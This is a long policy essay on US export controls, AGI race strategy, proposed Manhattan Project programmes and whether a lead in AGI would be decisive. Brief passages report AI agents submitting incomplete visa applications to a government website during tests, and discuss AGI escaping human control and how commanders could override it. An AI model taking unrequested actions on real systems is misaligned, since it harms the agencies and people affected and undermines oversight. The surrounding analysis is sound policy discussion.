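Chhabra explained the choice of targets two weeks later, in a public conversation published as Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said there was no point in restricting something China could copy overnight or buy from a firm in another country. Chipmaking machines passed the first test because they were "some of the most exquisite machinery around" and would take China years and enormous sums to reproduce. The controls could pass the second only if allies cooperated. He also restated Sullivan's point about the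 most critical technologies, saying the aim was now "absolute advantage". The two tests concern how well a control would work, so they would fit nearly any motive for wanting one.

### The October 2022 controls

Commerce published the new rules on 7 October 2022. Officials told the public at a briefing six days later that the controls reflected Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients. The rules had several parts:

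- Exporters needed a licence to sell China the fastest computing chips, or computers that contained them. Commerce would presume that the answer was no, with exceptions for some foreign-owned companies in China.
- They also needed one for many items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. Some of these restrictions reached products made outside the United States with American technology.
- Chinese factories that made advanced chips lost access to American equipment. The thresholds covered logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below with modern three-dimensional transistors, working memory of 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or more.
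- Americans could not help such factories develop or make those chips without permission, even if they didn't know what the chips were for.

The list comes from the department's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Commerce first controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, in January 2025, so Transformer is wrong to say that the October 2022 package also covered them.

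The stated reasons for the export controls were military first and human rights second. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. The Bureau also wrote that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI surveillance tools to track its own citizens.

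The officials referred to AI throughout their argument. They noted China's goal, set in its 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030, and said they wanted to limit its ability to "further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests. In the press release, they also mentioned earlier restrictions on particular companies' trade in chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". But they did not give AGI as a reason or claim that the first country to reach some level of AI would win.

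### The Situation Room exercise

The best evidence that Sullivan was thinking about AGI in 2022 is his own later account. He told TIME in 2025 that he had started a planning process in 2022 to prepare for AGI's possible arrival. In the White House Situation Room, officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the science office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence tried to work out what the United States and China would each do, "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold".

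Sullivan would not say how the exercise ended, and the details remain classified. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026), Tina Nguyen asked him whether any scenario had companies' interests winning out over the government's. He replied that the planners had assumed the export controls would stay in place and had not considered that an American president might relax them. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said.

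Nguyen describes AGI as only one possibility in the exercise, alongside trade wars and real wars, whereas TIME presents AGI's arrival as the exercise's purpose. The two articles are not independent, since both rely on Sullivan and Nguyen told him she was asking about his TIME interview. Neither gives the month of the exercise. If the planners treated the controls as a fixed assumption, they were probably testing how the race would go under a policy that officials had already adopted or settled on. In that case the controls are unlikely to have originated in the exercise, although people from the Commerce Department attended.

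### Tightening the rules

The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three more times before Biden left office, partly because Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to sell in China. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange.

| Date | Main restrictions | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
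| October 2023 | Most of the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China; sales to many other countries that might pass chips on | Military use of advanced AI; closing loopholes |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need; more chipmaking tools; 140 additional companies | Slowing Chinese AI that could change warfare, and China's own chip industry |
| January 2025 | Chips for most of the world, by quota; the weights of the most powerful closed models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance |

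The last of these was the AI Diffusion Framework, which Commerce released on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and others under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country got a national quota, and companies could obtain more if they met American security standards. It also required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

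Quotas for friendly countries such as India and Switzerland are hard to explain by China's missile programme alone. They make more sense if officials thought that the location of the largest AI data centres would matter a great deal in a few years, and that China might rent or smuggle what it could not buy. The official reasons concerned what powerful AI would help people do, such as build weapons, but did not mention a race to AGI. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply.

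### The two essays of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed a few months earlier, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Much of its roughly 165 pages extrapolates from past progress in AI. He wrote that OpenAI's models had advanced from the ability of a preschooler with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4 in 2023. He attributed the improvement to more compute, more efficient algorithms, and what he called "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles, for example by letting a model work through a problem in steps or use other software. If all three continued, he argued, there would be another jump of the same size by about 2027, and AI could then do the work of an AI researcher.

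At that point Aschenbrenner took up Good's argument. Companies could run millions of automated researchers, which might make a decade of progress in a year and reach superintelligence. He thought this would decide the military balance, so he wanted the laboratories to protect their secrets from China much better, and he expected the government to take over the work in something like a new Manhattan Project. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would also recognize AGI's importance, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". The early steps of the argument are better supported than the later ones. Compute and efficiency can be measured, but "preschooler" and "high-school student" are loose comparisons, and nothing in the trend shows that a model which passes school exams is halfway to doing research.

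The essay spread well beyond the AI industry. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it that September. In November the U.S.-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, though it is unclear whether the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner. He later founded an investment fund named after the essay. According to Transformer, the fund manages more than $1.5 billion.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of it is about curing diseases and reducing poverty. He avoids "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", which he compares to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. A short passage on peace and government sets out the "entente", a strategy he credits to unpublished work at RAND, which Matheny was running by then:

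1. A group of democracies secures its chip supply, builds powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the tools that make them.
2. It uses the resulting lead, which may be temporary, to gain military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's economic benefits to countries that support it and its aims.
4. More countries join, until the last holdouts are better off giving up the contest.

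Amodei's plan ends differently from the one in Aschenbrenner's essay. Amodei wants a coalition that grows to take in most of the world, including former rivals, and its lead needs to last only until then. The physicist Max Tegmark replied within days that the whole strategy was a delusion, because nobody knew how to control AGI and so no coalition could use it. Another difficulty is that China's leaders would have to watch a hostile alliance acquire military superiority and wait for an offer.

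Both essays came after the export controls of 2022 and 2023, so neither can have inspired them. The Diffusion Framework resembles the entente in giving allies easy access, denying it to rivals, and rewarding other countries that meet American conditions. But officials had been working toward quotas for some time, and export controls had separated allies from adversaries since the Cold War. The essays did more to help existing supporters argue for the policy in public than to inspire it.

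### How much of this was about AGI?

Transformer says that concern about AGI "partly" drove Biden's controls, along with the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. This fits the first controls poorly, because the same article says senior officials became increasingly worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nearly eight weeks after the first controls came out in October.

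Sullivan now describes those rules differently than his government did in 2022. He told The Verge that they restricted chips "for use for training of frontier AI models", but the officials who wrote them talked about nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance, with AI as one of the means. He may be giving the real motive, which would have sounded strange in a federal regulation at the time. Or later events may have colored his memory, since it is now much more impressive to have been thinking about AGI early. The records that could confirm his account are secret.

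The fact that the documents do not mention AGI is not strong evidence against an AGI motive either. Commerce must justify its rules on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and it needed Dutch and Japanese support to restrict chipmaking machines. Courts, allies and companies would all understand military modernisation as a reason, so an official who privately expected AGI by 2030 would probably have written much the same text.

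A general wish for technological supremacy explains the breadth of the 2022 rules better than AGI does. The rules' test for chips included the speed at which they exchange data, which matters most when thousands of chips work on one problem. Chips work this way in training a large AI model, but also in simulating a nuclear explosion, so the test fits the stated reason too. The limits on flash storage are harder to connect with AGI, because storage was not what held back Chinese laboratories, and a policy aimed only at the largest AI models could have left it out. Florian Klumpp and Jakob Hensing, in *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (2024), conclude that the slogan in their title describes Biden's technology policy better than "small yard, high fence", the administration's own phrase for strict protection of a few critical technologies.

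The case for an AGI motive is stronger for the later controls. By December 2024 Commerce was openly trying to slow China's advanced AI, and a month later it was controlling the weights of models more powerful than any then known. Buchanan's comments to Ezra Klein about keeping the lead on the way to AGI also support this motive. But even he seems to claim less for the controls than the race framing suggests. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a conversation recorded in late 2025, covers how leading in compute "buys the U.S. time, not safety", and why the advantage disappears unless the country also builds power supply, enforces its rules and gets its own agencies to use AI.

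## What has the US government done to pursue AGI?

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Sullivan presented at the National War College the same day. The memorandum gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. It refers to "frontier" models and "increasingly general-purpose" systems rather than AGI. It makes no claim to know how far AI will go, only that the forces behind AI's recent progress show "little sign of abating".

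Most of the tasks made sense whether or not AGI was coming. The State Department, the Pentagon and Homeland Security had to use their legal powers to attract skilled foreigners. The White House had to help speed up permits for data centres, clean power and transmission lines. Intelligence officials had to list the ways foreign governments were most likely to disrupt the supply of chips and other things that AI developers need.

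The officials came closest to the idea of AGI in their instructions for testing. The AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities", an early form of recursive self-improvement. The officials treated this last ability as a danger rather than a way to extend the American lead.

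Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before leaving office, so its 90-day deadlines fell two days after he left and its 180-day deadlines fell in April 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum. His Commerce Department later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testing of AI models has stayed voluntary, including under an order the administration issued in June 2026.

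### A Manhattan Project on paper

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal appeared in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. It was the first of 32 recommendations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

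The commission's definition mixes AGI with superintelligence, so a contract that used it would be open to dispute. A company could claim to have finished once its system matched people, while the government could insist that it continue work until no human could beat the system at any task. The Washington Times (2024) gave a third definition, AI that surpasses anything China has created. American companies had already met that definition, by the commission's own account.

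The commissioners asked Congress for two things. The first was broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually approves spending a year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise a company several years of work. A company would want that promise before deciding to build a huge data centre for the government.

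The second was a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. Orders can be rated DO or DX, and a supplier must prioritise DO orders over ordinary ones and DX orders over both. For example, if a factory has promised transformers to a power company with an ordinary order, an army base with a DO order and an AI data centre with a DX order, and can't deliver them all on time, it must supply the data centre first.

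The DX rating works because few programmes have it. Most weapons orders carry only a DO rating, so they would have to wait behind AI companies' orders whenever both needed the same parts. If every AI company's orders had a DX rating, the ratings couldn't help a supplier choose between two of them. The commissioners did not say which companies or parts they meant. They also gave no budget, lead agency or date, and no plan for controlling AGI once it existed.

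### The evidence and its defenders

The commissioners mentioned AGI in their recommendation but not in the analysis that should support it. Their evidence was about AI in general, and most of it showed the United States ahead. They cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. They also cited engineers who put Chinese companies' models at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said two years. They thought censorship might hold Chinese models back, because each company had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that its model would refuse to answer, about half of them political.

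Some of the evidence was more worrying. By June 2024, analysts thought that models from the Chinese companies Baidu and Zhipu matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. China's government had led more than $150 billion of investment in chips since 2014. Chinese companies also had ways around the controls: iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting time on Nvidia chips it could not buy.

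A reader could reasonably conclude from this that the United States had a lead and should protect it, but a crash programme for AGI needs a further argument, either that the first country to get AGI keeps its advantage or that China was already running such a programme. The commissioners asserted that being first matters in some technologies, without showing that AGI is one of them. They also referred to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The error doesn't refute their strategic argument, but it suggests that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text.

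The commissioners also criticised China's state-led innovation, describing inefficiencies "inherent in its state-directed innovation system" and citing research that most Chinese government investment funds fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. An American AGI programme could run into the same problems. The commissioners' best reply would be that they wanted to pay private companies rather than replace them.

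Two commissioners made roughly that case to Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said the government would work through contracts, as it had for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The comparison is only partly right. Private companies built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, but the Army directed it and was the only customer, whereas AI companies in 2025 had their own investors, products and plans.

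When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, he answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That explains who he would prefer to own AGI, but doesn't address whether anyone could control it. He did accept that there were "definitely risks along the way". Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, wasn't troubled by the lack of regulation and said he would worry more if the country were complacent while China surged ahead.

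The interview took place soon after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had surprised Washington with how good its models were. Kuiken said he had warned his colleagues to expect such surprises at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone thought. His argument for a programme as insurance has some force, since a government can be badly wrong about a rival's secret work. But no intelligence could count against it, because finding a Chinese AGI programme would be a reason to race, and finding none could mean the agencies had missed it. The argument also gives no basis for deciding how large the US programme should be. Congress has not created the programme.

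### Several projects instead of one

The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted more than one Manhattan Project. It addressed its proposals to the incoming administration in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, which dates from about January 2025. Its staff pointed out that the United States had "no explicitly named national AGI program", while two research institutes in Beijing openly aimed at AGI. They proposed:

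- a set of parallel "moonshots" to acquire AGI for national security
- a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge and the president's AI adviser overseeing the work
- a six-month steering committee of scientists and technologists who would report directly to the president, modelled on the 1940 committee whose members drove the development of radar and the atomic bomb
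- a national infrastructure bank that would offer loans and buy shares in AGI projects

The general would play the same role as the army general in Operation Warp Speed, the crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Construction would also be faster on a military base, because the government could approve permits quickly and use its own engineers.

The case for several moonshots rests on the claim that AGI "is not a pure hardware game". If the main obstacle is a lack of new ideas, five teams with different approaches have a better chance than one team five times as large. If it is compute, dividing a scarce supply of chips five ways might leave each team with too few to train a frontier model. The Special Competitive Studies Project did not settle which obstacle is the main one. It called its plans "affordable" without giving a price, and it left open how much of AGI development the government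 should take over from companies.

Some of this happened in a different form. In January 2025 Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to lease federal land for AI data centres. Trump replaced the order with his own that July, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Private companies would build the data centres and use them for their own business, whereas the government would have owned the Washington cluster.

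### A committee, a plan and a mission

In December 2025, Congress included a Pentagon steering committee to plan for AGI in the annual defence act, adopting a version of a proposal by Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The committee must study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing with it, work out how commanders could still override systems that approach or achieve AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to build AGI or provide money to do so, and the committee's work would be just as necessary if a company or China built AGI first.

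The White House had published its own strategy that July, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It proposes more than 90 actions and never uses the term AGI. *Winning the Race* argues that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and get the economic and military benefits. So a country could win this race without the most capable model if enough of the world used its chips, cloud services and software.

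The plan's main proposals fit that aim. Agencies would speed up permits for data centres, encourage American companies to publish models that anyone can download, and help sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. The plan also called for government testers to look for national-security risks in frontier models, and for tighter enforcement of export controls. Trump ordered some of this work, including the export packages, to start the same day.

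In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the closest the government has come to the commission's proposal, at least in its language. His order called for an effort comparable in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. It requires the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, train models for science, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The department soon announced about $320 million in investments, as well as agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

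The order aims to speed up progress in fields such as fusion energy, new materials and biotechnology, and does not name AGI. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement might see it as a step towards AGI, since a system that can run experiments in chemistry might learn to run them on AI models. But the Energy Department doesn't have to pursue that, and $320 million would buy only a small part of the computing power that a leading AI company uses.

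### Selling chips to the rival

The administration's chip policy is harder to reconcile with a race to AGI. The Commerce Department moved in both directions over 20 months:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits |
| July and August 2025 | The administration reverses course, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to hand over 15% of the revenue from such sales |
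| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is several times faster than the H20, in return for 25% |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts to consider H200 sales case by case, with limits on quantity and independent testing |
| November 2026 | Commerce issues a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in other countries |

Officials who favoured the sales wanted American technology to hold a large share of the world market. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States would win if most of the world ran on American chips and models. He also wrote that August that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were converging in performance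 and no company was pulling far ahead.

The USCC had described the mechanism behind this theory a year earlier. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software Nvidia has been developing since 2004. As Nvidia sells more chips, more people learn CUDA, which leads their employers to buy more Nvidia chips. Huawei was trying to start the same cycle with its own chips and software, and claimed 1.8 million developers in 2023, compared with Nvidia's four million. If American officials block Nvidia's sales to China, Chinese programmers have little choice but to learn Huawei's system and report its bugs.

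Huawei had already done something similar with phones. After Washington cut it off from Google's services in 2019, many Western critics dismissed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, as a copy of Android that would never seriously compete with it. Five years later, HarmonyOS ran on more than 900 million devices. The example only partly supports the case for selling, because Huawei could write a phone operating system without the advanced chipmaking machines it needs to match Nvidia.

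Selling these chips to China is very hard to defend if the first country to reach AGI will dominate from then on, because no amount of revenue or loyalty to CUDA would make up for helping China get there first. Sacks did not expect AGI to give any country that kind of lasting dominance, so he saw a Chinese laboratory with American chips as a customer as well as a competitor. Chinese officials weakened his argument by discouraging companies from buying the H20, since the United States cannot win market share in China if Chinese companies don't buy its chips.

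The market-share theory also has a problem, because chips and models are different markets. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Nvidia's chips adds to America's share of the chip market but may reduce its share of the model market. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that companies across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The committee found that the United States had no alternative at the same price and performance. It compared the models' spread to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American phone networks, which took years and billions of dollars to undo.

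None of the committee's five main findings involves AGI. Its members worried about dependence on China, the copying of American models and hidden security flaws, all of which can do harm with today's systems. They wanted an American alternative to Chinese models, better records of which models companies use, and penalties for copying.

By then the disagreement over chips had become public. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress had criticised the Commerce Department for not doing enough to stop the diversion of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The rule on remote access followed. Like the Biden-era controls, it is meant to limit Chinese companies' computing power. An official who cared only about market share would have welcomed a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia.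 Neither theory explains the government's 15% and 25% cuts, which suggest that at least some of the chip policy was about revenue and bargaining with Beijing.

### "Super intelligence" becomes the official word

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for artificial intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Agencies must use the term, or the abbreviation "SI", in official documents. Because the term now covers all AI, including spam filters, its use in a federal document no longer shows that an official expects AGI or wants to build it.

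The same day, Trump and executives from leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It commits the companies to manage the risks of what they build but sets no target for building anything.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside the government. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models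 and the harm that too much regulation could do. If the 120 days began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Two days later, Clayton said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was considering a duty to report incidents because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests that summer. He said companies are responsible when their products do this.

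*Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Clayton as saying that "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". He was commenting on the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accused of hiding a recording device in the company's office, and he was talking about protecting the industry from spies. Under the September order, "super intelligence" just means AI, so his statement is not an official commitment to reach superintelligence before China.

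Two Democratic representatives, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that the Force would achieve much. Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. Their criticism also applies to the accord, since a later president could drop both without a vote.

The Justice Department followed in November with its own Super Intelligence task force. Its job is to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from stealing or misusing American AI, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*.

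Some in Congress want to ban superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposes the kind of ban that Senator Bernie Sanders called for in September 2026. It uses "superintelligence" in the older sense and would outlaw what the Review Commission had asked Congress to fund in the second half of its definition. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January. Novak reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November, which could help a new version, although Trump could still veto it.

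### The commission's new priorities

The Review Commission has meanwhile turned to more practical concerns. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then its vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网 that relays a Reuters report. The commission argued that American AI companies had used up most of the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from factories, vehicles and robots that couldn't be scraped from websites.

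The commission published its annual report on 18 November 2026. It has 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers data and the "AI tech stack", from chips to finished applications, among other topics. Press coverage, such as 聯合新聞網's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), concentrated on sensitive data, semiconductor production and Taiwan's ability to withstand Chinese pressure.

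The commissioners still regarded computing power as America's main advantage. According to UA.News, they wrote that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI. They thought a large gap in computing power remained, mainly because of American export restrictions. That is a reason to keep the restrictions regardless of whether or when AGI arrives.

### Is there a federal programme to build AGI?

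No publicly known federal programme has both the money and the instructions to build AGI. The Genesis Mission is funded for a different purpose, and the Pentagon's steering committee, whose instructions do cover AGI, only plans for it. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but these were to apply their AI to military work. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, depends on private investors, although OpenAI, one of its founders, intends to build AGI.

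A secret programme is possible. The 2024 memorandum had a classified annex, and Congress approves classified spending every year. A government laboratory that trained its own frontier models would be hard to hide, because it would need roughly the 100,000 processors that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra and the electricity to run them. A secret contract with one of the companies to do the work in its existing data centres would be much easier to hide.

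## Would the first country to reach AGI gain a decisive advantage?

A federal programme to build AGI would be much easier to justify if the first country to get there could dominate all the others. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which participants recommended an American response to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant skipping the government's usual procedures.

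The first country to develop a technology usually gains some advantage for a while. To be a decisive strategic advantage, it has to survive a rival's responses, including copying or stealing the technology, building defences against it or threatening nuclear war.

### The case for a decisive advantage

The argument has four steps:

1. One country's AI systems take over most of its AI research, so a small lead grows.
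2. The country puts its better AI to work on weapons, cyberattacks and manufacturing.
3. The results let it disable a rival's armed forces, including the nuclear weapons that deter an attack.
4. The rival can no longer resist, so the leader can keep it from ever catching up.

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out a military version of the argument. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. In his scenario, robots would do the factory work, so the leading country could also build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

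Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more. He points out that the difference in technology "wasn't godlike" and still decided the war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a gap this large, and that a lead of a few months could do the same if AI improves fast enough.

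The Gulf War shows what better technology can do once an army has it. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, whereas the leading country in Aschenbrenner's scenario would have to do much of that after its AI had produced the designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects nuclear deterrence to fail too. A nuclear power deters attack with its second-strike capability, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy the attacker's cities. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

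In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND gave the Senate a more cautious account in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers "at the touch of a button", and said AGI might allow a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. That claim is narrower than Aschenbrenner's, since the victim may still have its missiles. Mitre's other four problems are that AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own outside human control, or make countries so nervous that they start a war. Most of these could hurt the country that got AGI first as badly as any other.

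Lasting dominance might not require a wonder weapon. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations to examine when an early lead in AGI lasts. A leader could improve its AI systems with the data they collect in use, or spend its profits on data centres that the rival can't match. Either process could widen a lead even if AI never did AI research. In some runs, the follower caught up because technology spread and new investment took time to pay off. In the rest, the feedback passed a critical strength and a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The results show that permanent economic dominance is possible under some assumptions, but they don't show which assumptions are true. The follower also did much better if it acted while the gap was still small, so a leader should expect an early reaction.

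CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the contest into four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI
- one of them is on the cusp of it
- one has it and the other doesn't
- both have it

The leading country would probably have to secure its dominance while it alone had AGI, so whether its advantage is decisive depends largely on how long that period lasts and how much the country can do in it.

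### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Suppose AI capability doubles every D months in both countries, and one country is L months ahead. At any moment, the leader's AI is 2<sup>L/D</sup> times as capable as the rival's.

| Lead (L) | Doubling time (D) | Leader's AI compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times as capable |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times as capable |
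| 12 months | 4 months | 8 times as capable |

In this example, speeding up progress fourfold increases the leader's advantage more than tripling its lead does. This is why Bostrom's condition about speed matters so much, and why Aschenbrenner can say that months might be enough. The example keeps the rival L months behind, however large the capability ratio gets. If the leader's AI speeds up only the leader's research, the lead grows. With a doubling time of four months, a lead that grows from six months to 18 takes the leader's AI from about three times as capable as the rival's to about 23 times.

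The leader still has to turn its AI into something it can use. Suppose its AI designs a weapon today. The rival will have equally good AI in L months. If the weapon takes longer than that to build, test and hand over to trained troops, the rival will have caught up in AI before the weapon enters service, and can spend the remaining time on a defence or a copy. The times to field a weapon in this table are only examples:

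| Time to field the weapon | With a lead of 4 months | With a lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, for a cyberattack | Leader has it for 3 months before the rival's AI catches up | Leader has it for 11 months before the rival's AI catches up |
| 18 months, for a new drone | Rival's AI catches up 14 months before the drone enters service | Rival's AI catches up 6 months before the drone enters service |

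A rival that catches up in AI must still build the drone. If both countries need 18 months to field it, the leader will have it first by the length of its original lead. But if that lead is four months and the rival has factories that let it field the drone in 12 months, the rival will have it after 16 months, two months before the leader. A short lead in AI is therefore most useful for cyberattacks, which need no factories, and much less useful for submarines or missile defences.

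These ratios don't measure military power. METR's time horizon, a common yardstick, is the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time. By this measure, an AI that can do eight-hour software jobs is twice as capable as one that can do four-hour jobs, but that doesn't mean it makes an army twice as strong. Another yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores AI systems in points. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) have to choose a formula to express capability growth as a percentage, and a different formula would give a different percentage.

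### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If capability doubled every four months, those gaps would make the best American model between two and 11 times as capable as the best Chinese one.

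Other estimates differ a lot. In 2024, the U.S.-China Commission cited estimates that Chinese models were at least a year behind. Colin Kahl, who was a senior Pentagon official under Biden, finds in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally for many practical jobs, such as translating documents or writing routine code. He thinks America's biggest advantage is computing power. American companies control about 70% of the world's total, and Chinese companies control about 10%.

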